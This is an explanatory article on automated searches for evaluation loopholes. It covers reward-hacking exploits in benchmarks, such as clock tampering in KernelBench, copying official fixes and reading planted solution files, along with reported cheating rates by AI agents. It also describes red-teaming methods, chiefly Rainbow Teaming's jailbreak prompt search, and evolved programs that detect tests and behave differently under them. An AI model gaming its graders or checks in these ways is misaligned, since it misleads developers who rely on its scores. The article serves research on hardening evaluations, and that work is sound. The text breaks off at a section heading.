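# Diversity versus competence in automated search for evaluation loopholes and exploits

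## What automated searchers look for, and how success differs from coverage

Automated search for evaluation loopholes uses computer programs to find flaws in a test before someone else exploits them. Most of the tests concern AI systems: benchmarks that rank language models, reward functions that guide their training, and safety training meant to make them refuse harmful requests. A *searcher* is any automated process that proposes candidate exploits or attacks and receives feedback on whether they work. Some searchers are evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions over many generations. Others are language-model agents, which can read files, run code and retry after a failure.

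The strongest available searcher may not be the best choice for a developer. It can find the same few flaws repeatedly, and several varied or weaker searchers might together find flaws that it misses. Whether they do has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Loopholes and red-team failures

Suppose the task is to speed up a numerical program. A *verifier*, the program that grades the task, checks that the output is correct, times the run and awards a score for the speedup. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that KernelBench, a benchmark of this kind, timed runs with a clock that the submitted code could alter. Code that tampers with the clock can make a run appear to take no time, so an unoptimised program earns an infinite speedup. The alterable clock is the *loophole*. Tampering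 with it is an *exploit*, a way to score well that the designers did not intend. Researchers call the use of such exploits reward hacking.

A single task can have several loopholes. Another task that Zhong and colleagues examined asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed the check in three unrelated ways: using counterfeit software packages, a dummy process in place of the real one, and a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions. Fixing one of these loopholes leaves the other two open.

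Red teaming looks for failures in a model's own behaviour. An *attacker* model writes requests meant to get a *target* model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a *judge*, often another language model, decides whether the attack worked. The loophole here is a gap in the safety training, such as a kind of role play or fictional framing that it did not cover.

Developers have practical reasons to look for both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that reward hacking makes benchmark scores untrustworthy, directs research effort toward methods that only appear to work, and adds to safety risk when the behavior carries over to other settings. One of their examples is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers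 by copying the official fixes from the project's history. The damage compounds during training because, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out, training on a reward reinforces whatever satisfies it, whether a trick or a real solution.

People cannot do all of this checking by hand. Wang and colleagues note that new benchmarks appear every month, each with its own grading code. Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them, and the models found exploits in 323 (16%).

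### Two ways to report success

The usual measure in red teaming is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work. In coding and mathematics researchers more often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Because p is not known in advance, evaluators draw n samples, count the number c that succeed, and calculate the probability that a random k of the n include at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses n = 256 and reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because further training can raise one end of the curve while lowering the other.

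Mixing the two measures leads to bad comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published result in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method had 392 sampled responses per request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the gap provides little evidence about which method is better.

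Their follow-up experiment bears more directly on diversity. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. Some settings raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to work on any one try, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small chance that added up over 49 tries.

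Temperature changes a model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over its possible outputs. If output j has probability q_j, entropy is −Σ q_j log₂ q_j, in bits. It is zero when the model always gives the same output and highest when all outputs are equally likely. Training can also lower entropy. *Post-training* turns a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant or a reasoner. When post-training uses reinforcement learning, entropy can fall sharply (*entropy collapse*), and the model then repeats a few kinds of output.

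The judge that scores attacks is another source of error in attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two targets, their measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

### Coverage

An attacker with a high success rate may have found one flaw and used it a thousand times. *Coverage* is the number of distinct flaws that a searcher finds at least once within a given budget of attempts. If p_i is the chance that one attempt finds flaw i, the expected coverage after k attempts is

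coverage(k) = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Each term is the pass@k formula for a single flaw. Some authors use "coverage" differently. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) cites earlier work in which it meant the fraction of problems a model can solve or the fraction of prompts that can break the model.

Suppose a system has ten flaws. On each attempt, searcher A has a 50%, 30% and 10% chance of finding three of them, respectively, and no chance of finding the other seven. Searcher B has a 3% chance per attempt of finding each of the ten. If no attempt hits more than one flaw, A's attack success rate is 90% and B's is 30%.

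| Attempts | A: expected distinct flaws | B: expected distinct flaws | A: chance of any success | B: chance of any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | over 99% | 83% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | over 99% | 97% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.5 | over 99% | over 99% |

Searcher B matches A's count of distinct flaws at the tenth attempt and then exceeds it, while A's count stops at three. Yet by 30 attempts, the two searchers look identical in their chance of at least one success. The difference shows up in the entropy of their successful attempts across flaws, which is 1.35 bits for A and 3.32 bits for B.

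Using both searchers finds more distinct flaws than using either alone, at least for a small budget. Ten attempts split evenly between A and B find 3.3 distinct flaws on average, compared with 2.6 for ten attempts by one of them alone. A finds the easy flaws quickly, and B has some chance of finding the rest.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example of a similar reversal for coding problems. A model that solves three problems with chances of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 has a pass@1 of 53%. One with chances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 has a pass@1 of 13%, but does better with roughly 20 to 2,000 attempts.

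A's mean chance over all ten flaws is 0.09, three times B's. Putting that average into the formula would give the wrong prediction that A finds essentially everything within 100 attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves that replacing unequal chances with their mean never understates coverage and usually overstates it.

According to the same paper, the formula assumes that the searcher repeats a fixed procedure, so it does not learn from failures and its chances stay the same. The formula above also gives all flaws equal weight, whereas the paper allows a separate weight for each. If A's three flaws were the dangerous ones, a developer might reasonably prefer A at any budget.

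Failed attempts also provide limited evidence about what a searcher can find. Suppose A had one chance in 10,000 of finding each of the other seven flaws on each attempt. A hundred attempts would then add 0.07 flaws on average, so the results would usually look the same as if A had no chance of finding them, though with unlimited attempts it would find all ten. When an experimenter writes that a searcher "cannot" find a flaw, the evidence usually shows only that it did not find the flaw in the number of attempts made.

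### Four differences behind "weaker" and "stronger"

A and B differ in more than one way, as do most real searchers that people rank as stronger or weaker. It helps to distinguish four things.

A searcher's capability, meaning what it can do at all, determines which of the p_i are zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that with repeated sampling, the share of problems a model solves levels off at the share it has some chance of solving, and no sampling budget raises that limit.

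Concentration is how narrowly a searcher's outputs cluster. In *Mastermind* (2026), a paper on reproducing known software vulnerabilities, a frontier coding agent made eight independent attempts at one task. All were minor variants of one idea, and all failed. On a second task, independent attempts kept aiming at the same mechanism, while a version of the agent that revised its approach after each failure succeeded on the eighth try. The model may well have been capable of the right idea all along. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports a trade-off between success and variety over 400 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite fully compromised the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in only 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Many routes can lead to the same weakness, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini had better coverage. Designers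 can also build variety into the search itself with *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds instead of one overall best.

Willingness is whether the searcher attacks at all. A searcher that refuses to search has no coverage, however capable it is. In *Mastermind*, a Claude model refused one of the tasks before doing any useful work on it, so the result doesn't measure its ability. Willingness also varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Astra is among the strongest models on the market, so its low rate probably doesn't reflect a lack of ability.

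Information is what the searcher knows about the verifier. A *blind* searcher works without the verifier's source code, and a *verifier-aware* one may read it. Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit on one KernelBench task that inflates the speedup by slowing down the reference program. None of 49 blind attempts found it. Verifier-aware searchers found it twice, although Zhong and colleagues think a blind searcher could in principle have worked it out.

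Experiments on diversity and competence sometimes vary one of these four factors at a time and sometimes several at once. If a small model with source access beats a large model without it, the result shows the value of information but may show nothing about the effect of size.

### Why distinct flaws are hard to count

Measuring coverage requires a rule for when two findings are the same flaw. Two wordings of one attack should count once, but where one attack ends and another begins is a matter of judgement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats two attacks as distinct mainly when they differ materially in their causal mechanism or in the part of the system they hit. Malicious instructions that reach an agent by web page, email or document can therefore count as one attack if they all work because the agent fails to distinguish instructions from data.

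How finely findings are grouped can determine how varied they appear. Wang and colleagues found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, and the same flaws fall into eight classes. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) sorts 3,632 successful exploit runs from the audit by Zhong and colleagues into a handful of overlapping categories, and 2,243 of the runs fall into one category, programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) meets the same problem outside security, in counting the distinct criteria that models can put into words. When the criteria were grouped finely by shared words, nearly every one was its own kind and the supply of new kinds appeared endless.

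Automatic clustering still requires judgement. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) grouped the successful requests of two versions of an attacker by meaning. The more aggressive version produced 24 clusters and the subtler one 14, but both covered about the same range of harms. The aggressive version had more successes to cluster, and its groups were finer.

Measuring coverage also requires the total number of things to find, which nobody knows for a real system. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see from those they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next sample will be something new by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of samples. Böhme tried this on a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to software to try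 to crash it. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 execution paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. A related estimate put the fuzzer's coverage at 77.6% of the paths it could reach, rising to 97.9% after a day.

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the flaws a searcher could reach. After 100 attempts, searcher A will almost certainly have seen each of its three flaws several times and none exactly once. The estimate of what remains is then zero, although the system has seven more flaws. Böhme distinguishes a searcher's effectiveness, the number of flaws within its reach, from its efficiency, the number it finds per attempt. A is efficient but not very effective. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that the estimate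 errs on the high side on average, but this applies only to the searcher that did the sampling. Reports from beta testers, for example, bound what similar users will run into, but not what a different searcher might find. Capture–recapture methods instead estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between independent inspectors. If the searchers share a blind spot, their findings overlap more, which makes the search appear more complete than it is.

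### Environments with planted loopholes

Planting loopholes is one way around not knowing how many an environment contains. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with TextArena, a collection of text games. Its version, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the agent under test a mock file system that its opponent does not have. It plants four kinds of loophole across 21 games: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's rules, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent alter what the opponent reads. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the planted bug allows a larger disk to go on top of a smaller one. Software records when an agent uses any of these loopholes, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

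Across 12 models, agents used the rule bugs in 34.8% of runs on average, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the hidden solution in 12.7% and tampered with the opponent's input in 3.8%. Individual models behaved quite differently. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited rule bugs in 28% of runs, while GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. A single score for "tendency to exploit" would not predict which loopholes each model reveals, so there is a modest case for using more than one searcher.

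Roth and colleagues also varied how well they hid the solution in the word game Wordle, from stating its location in the prompt to putting it in an encrypted file deep among decoys. Models used the loophole steadily less as the solution became better hidden. Two of the five models took the solution every time they were told where it was, but never when they had to look for it. In another Wordle experiment, models played ten games in a row and kept memory between games. A model that had used the loophole once almost always used it again. Only one loophole was available, so the experiment cannot show whether success with one exploit stops a model from looking for others.

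Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic programming and system tasks. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, with a note describing its contents. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, producing 2,225 recorded runs. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A vague request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction to leave solution and test files alone reduced it to zero. The most explicit instruction named the folder, so the model had more information about the loophole but used it less, which suggests that the instructions changed its willingness to use the loophole. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate instead rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the vague one, and was still 16.3% when the instruction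 forbade reading the folder by name.

These figures do not carry over to other kinds of loophole. Four of the models were also tested on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by satisfying tests that contradict the task, and they cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, none of the four cheated on more than 2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench.

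A planted loophole provides ground truth only about its own use. The benchmark's paper describes it as "sound but not complete". Every flag marks a real use of a planted file, but the monitors detect nothing else, so the measured rates of exploitation are lower bounds. An agent that exploited a new flaw in one of the 89 tasks without using a planted file would be counted as honest.

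## Novelty search and MAP-Elites in mazes and robots

Evolutionary computation allows a fairly clean test of variety, because a researcher can change what a search rewards and keep everything else the same. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, such as small neural networks that steer a robot, and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the better ones. The score, called *fitness*, normally measures progress toward a goal. Novelty search replaces it with a reward for new behavior. MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, keeps the score but compares each solution only with others of its kind. Rainbow Teaming later applied MAP-Elites to prompts that attack language models.

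### Deception and stepping stones

A score that rewards getting closer to the goal can lead a search into a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer first has to push the fingers together. A search that scored attempts by how far apart the fingers were would reject that first move. Lehman and Stanley call such a score *deceptive* and call the intermediate solutions that lead to the goal *stepping stones*.

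Under their working definition, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. This is somewhat circular, since one learns that a score was deceptive by watching a search fail. A developer can't use the definition to check in advance whether a verifier's remaining loopholes lie behind low-scoring steps.

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe a failure of this kind. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve images by choosing which ones to breed. Visitors without a particular target reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley then gave the same algorithm the skull as its goal and ran it 20 times for 30,000 generations each, but no run reproduced the picture. The comparison is a little unfair to the automated search,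 which had to hit one particular picture while visitors could stop at any they liked. Visitors starting afresh would probably not have reached the skull again either. Still, resemblance to the skull was evidently a poor guide to the images that had led to it.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search ignores the goal while choosing which candidates to breed. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot stopped.
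2. The algorithm runs each candidate and compares its behaviour with the current population and with an archive of past behaviours. The candidate's novelty is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive.
4. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation.
5. The algorithm checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stops if one has.

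In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ_i dist(x, μ_i), for i = 1 to k

where μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptions. The archive discourages the search from going back to places it has already explored.

Novelty search differs from trying every candidate because there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. Many different neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and only the first few earn much reward for it. Once robots have reached the easy places, a robot has to get further into the maze to count as new.

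### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two simulated mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. The robot had six distance sensors, four sensors that showed the direction of the goal, and a fixed time to reach it. One search scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its behaviour description. Both used NEAT with the same settings. NEAT begins with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A third version selected parents at random.

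| Maze | Goal-driven runs that succeeded | Random selection | Novelty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 |

On the medium maze, the goal-driven search always succeeded, but it took about three times as many evaluations as the novelty-driven search (56,334 on average, against 18,274). On the hard maze, where a robot has to pass through areas with much lower scores before it can reach the goal, the goal-driven search did no better than random selection. (Lehman and Stanley report 3 successes for it, then 4 later in the paper, but the comparison holds either way.) The goal-driven robots clustered in the dead ends, while the novelty-driven robots spread out over the whole maze.

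This experiment mainly changes concentration, one of the four differences between searchers described in the previous section. Both searches could build the same networks, so they had the same capability. If anything, novelty search had less information, because its reward did not depend on where the goal was.

The search also needed candidates that behaved differently, not just ones with different network structures. NEAT already protects candidates with unusual structures from being crowded out, and it did so in both versions, but the goal-driven search still failed.

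Each maze has only one goal, so these results measure the chance of reaching it and provide little evidence about coverage. A maze with many exits, some of them down unpromising corridors, would test coverage better.

Novelty search also did better on a harder problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, its gaits covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the search that rewarded distance. Its best gait covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for the distance-driven search. More than 40% of the distance-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, which cover a little distance but don't lead to better gaits.

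The maze result seems to hold beyond two layouts. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) compared three search methods on four designed mazes and 60 randomly generated ones. The methods were goal-driven search, novelty search and their own method, which rewards behaviour that departs from predictions based on recent generations. Novelty search and their own method both ignore the goal, and both beat goal-driven search.

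### Where novelty search wanders or loses

The last row of the table covers a maze with two outer walls removed. A robot could drive off into empty space, and each slightly different direction counted as a new behaviour. With so many ways to be new, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-driven search succeeded in 2, which is not significantly worse, so switching back to the goal did not help.

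A reward for novelty can also have loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an agent that Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first room and then stayed near some animated water and flowers, where the changing picture kept earning it rewards. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

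Much therefore depends on how behaviour is described. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions on the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, instead of once at the end, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares, and treating all robots in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still solved the maze. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal did more damage, because it lumps together robots in different parts of the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The equivalent mistake in a search for exploits would be to describe each attempt only by its score, because two unrelated exploits that both earn full marks would then look the same.

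Novelty search helps less when the score is not deceptive. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, evolved controllers for seven simulated robots that had to gather in one place. Ordinary search usually did well on this task. Over 30 runs, the best scores from novelty search were about as high as those from ordinary search when it used the fullest description of behaviour, but significantly lower when the description recorded only the number of clusters the robots formed.

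Even so, novelty search found kinds of solution that ordinary search rarely explored. In some of them, the robots first spread out to the walls and then used the walls to find each other. Ordinary search seldom produced this behavior because spreading out lowers the score at first. It made 0.15% and 0.14% of its attempts in two high-scoring regions where the robots move apart before gathering, compared with 1.90% and 3.50% for novelty search. The variety would have been very useful to someone who wanted a list of the ways to gather, but not to someone who wanted one good controller.

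Ordinary search can also outperform search that rewards novelty. In *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021) evolved settings for simulated particles that carry a drug to a tumour. They compared a plain genetic algorithm, scored by the number of surviving cancer cells, with versions that mixed novelty into the score. Versions with a modest weight on novelty were ahead after four generations, but the plain algorithm was ahead after ten. The version with the heaviest weight never improved on its random starting population. The test was small, with 20 candidates and three starting populations, and did not include pure novelty search.

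A person can limit the wandering by choosing which novelties to follow. Woolley and Stanley had a user pick promising robots from a small set, then ran a short novelty or goal-driven search from those picks. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites looks for the best solution of every kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the procedure:

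1. The researcher chooses a performance measure and a few features, and divides each feature into intervals. Together the intervals form a grid. For robot designs, performance could be speed and the features height and weight.
2. The algorithm generates some random candidates, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, only the better one stays.
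3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the occupant, by mutation or by combining it with another candidate.
4. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy moves in if the cell is empty, or replaces the occupant if it performs better.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the budget runs out, and returns the whole grid.

In MAP-Elites, a slow, heavy robot survives until the search finds a faster one of the same height and weight. In ordinary search, it would have to compete with light robots and would soon disappear. Novelty search might keep it because it is unusual, but would not select for speed.

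Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with ordinary search, random sampling and a version of novelty search that includes local competition. Each method evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and the grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. All the methods had the same number of evaluations, with 20 runs each. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and had the best networks in them. It also found the best single network, which was the only goal of ordinary search. Random sampling filled the second most cells, ahead of ordinary search, which kept breeding from its current best networks. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as an early draft and its data as preliminary, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

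Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestors of four solutions picked at random from the grid. Their lineages passed through many different regions, so a network of one kind often owed its quality to ancestors of another kind. They report that a separate study found that MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than a dedicated search for that cell did. If this holds more widely, seeking variety doesn't simply reduce a searcher's competence, because other kinds of solution supply the stepping stones to good ones.

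The MAP-Elites grid has limits too. An empty cell may mean that no solution with those features exists, or only that the search didn't find one. The researcher also has to choose the features, and each added feature multiplies the number of cells.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to build a store of different gaits that a six-legged robot could try if it were damaged. Each gait was described by the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, at five levels from 0 to 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm simulated 40 million gaits, the first 400 of them random, and filled about 13,000 cells with the fastest gait it had found for each.

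One cell required each of the robot's six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the team assumed this cell would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any contact before the flip didn't count.

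Variety clearly led to this discovery. A search for the fastest gait overall would have kept a robot on its back only if it outran all the others. This search found the gait because the grid had a cell for it. Nobody had put the cell there on purpose; it was one combination of six ordinary measurements. A grid can therefore reveal behaviors that its designers think impossible, but only if the chosen features can describe them.

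Dharna and colleagues report a close parallel with a simulated humanoid. Trials in this task usually end when the robot's torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed that rule and ran a quality-diversity method with foot contact as its features. The robot fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands raised and its feet barely touching the ground. This result is harder to credit to variety alone, because ordinary search might also have found the movement once the rule preventing it was removed.

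The stored gaits helped Cully and colleagues' robot recover from damage such as a missing leg. Such damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. With the grid to guide its trials, the robot typically found a gait of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second in about a minute, after some eight attempts. Standard optimisation without the grid found no working gait. Closing a loophole changes an attacker's conditions in much the same way. An attacker that has stored a variety of exploits can try others instead of starting again, as it would have to if it had kept only its best one.

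### What plain optimisation found

Most documented cases of evolutionary search exploiting simulators and scoring code involve no reward for variety. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from submissions by researchers in the field. They selected for surprise, so the collection cannot show how often each kind of search finds a flaw, but it shows that a search that only maximises a score can find many.

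Several of the flaws were in simulated physics. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures built from blocks and scored them by average speed over ground. The result was tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. When he scored swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator used a simple step-by-step method to calculate motion, and its errors built up at high speed, giving these creatures extra energy. Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately because the controller applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

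Other searches exploited the scoring code. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, scores each repaired version by the number of tests it passes. Given a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and every other candidate. A simple evolutionary method playing the Atari game Q\*bert found two bugs, one previously unknown, and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

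Newer systems give automated search more to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber evolved a controller inside a neural network trained to imitate the video game Doom. The controller moved in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, which would not work in the real game. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models can make such failures worse, and they also cite work by Pourcel and colleagues (2024) in which language models manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better.

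Lehman and colleagues suggest that so many searches end this way because a loophole is often easier to reach than the real solution. For example, falling over takes less coordination than walking. The score may be deceptive in the same sense as in the maze experiments, leading the search away from the intended goal, yet still guide it very well to the loophole. Variety should matter more for exploits that need several steps before they raise the score, but the stories contain few clear examples of those.

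Plain optimisation can also reveal several flaws in succession if someone repairs each one. Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some turned out to be tall towers that never moved. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and got creatures on long poles that tipped over head first and swung that block into the air. Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and got one with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next results violated a different physical law.

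Ofria had the same experience with self-copying programs. To stop mutations from speeding up their reproduction, he tested each mutant separately and removed the faster ones. Programs then evolved that recognised the fixed test inputs and stopped copying themselves during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

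A developer who can repair a flaw and search again may therefore need less variety, since each repair forces the search elsewhere. This approach requires a round of repairs for every flaw. It will also tend to miss any exploit that scores lower than an honest solution, because the search selects for higher scores.

Two cases of disabled robot arms show how hard it can be to tell which approach a flaw requires. In one, researchers locked a robot's gripper shut and used MAP-Elites to look for ways to move a small box. It found movements that forced the gripper open by striking the box, and the arm could then carry the box almost anywhere. In the other, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to bring an arm to a target, unaware that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks turned the arm's whole body by whipping its elbow back and forth. The search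 took five times as long as in earlier experiments, but a reward for reaching the target was enough to find the workaround.

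## Rainbow Teaming: searching a grid of attack types

Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid, to search for prompts that attack language models. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues introduced the method in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) because earlier automated attackers tended to settle on a few kinds of prompt. They used a grid for two reasons. A prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another, so the search can use it as a starting point. Developers also need many kinds of examples to diagnose a model or train it to resist attacks.

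### How the search works

The grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats five steps:

1. The algorithm picks a random prompt from the grid as the parent, and separately picks a cell for the new prompt. It favours cells whose current prompts score poorly on Llama Guard, a model that estimates how likely a response is to be unsafe.
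2. A *mutator* model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

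Llama 2 70B served as both mutator and judge. The judge voted several times on each pair of answers, in both orders, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell first and has the mutator write a prompt for it, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites measures a candidate and then finds the matching cell. Choosing the cell first makes the mutator attempt styles it would otherwise seldom produce. But the cell's label records only the mutator's instructions, and the search never checks that the prompt followed them.

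Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with Llama Guard's score. That version did better when Llama Guard measured its success but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was exploiting its own scorer. It also stopped improving once prompts reached the maximum score, whereas a judge that compares pairs of answers can always pick a more harmful one.

### Results against the Llama models

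After 2,000 iterations, 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The rate was 98% for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate for Llama 2-chat 7B to 51%. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

These figures, which Samvelyan and colleagues call attack success rates, are the percentage of cells whose surviving prompt works, not the percentage of all attempts that work. A run generates at least 32,000 candidates to fill its 100 cells. The 92% is therefore closer to a measure of coverage, except that it counts cells instead of flaws.

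However, the number of filled cells is a poor measure of how many distinct flaws the search has found. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. Their self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. In principle, all 100 prompts in a full grid could exploit the same flaw. The filter helps somewhat by making the wording differ, but differently worded prompts can still exploit the same flaw.

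A cell can also correspond to more than one flaw in the model. After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 runs, the success rate of prompts from three other runs fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model still reached 39%. This search used the same grid, mutator and number of iterations, so the earlier runs had probably missed many failures in cells they had already filled.

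### What the archive adds

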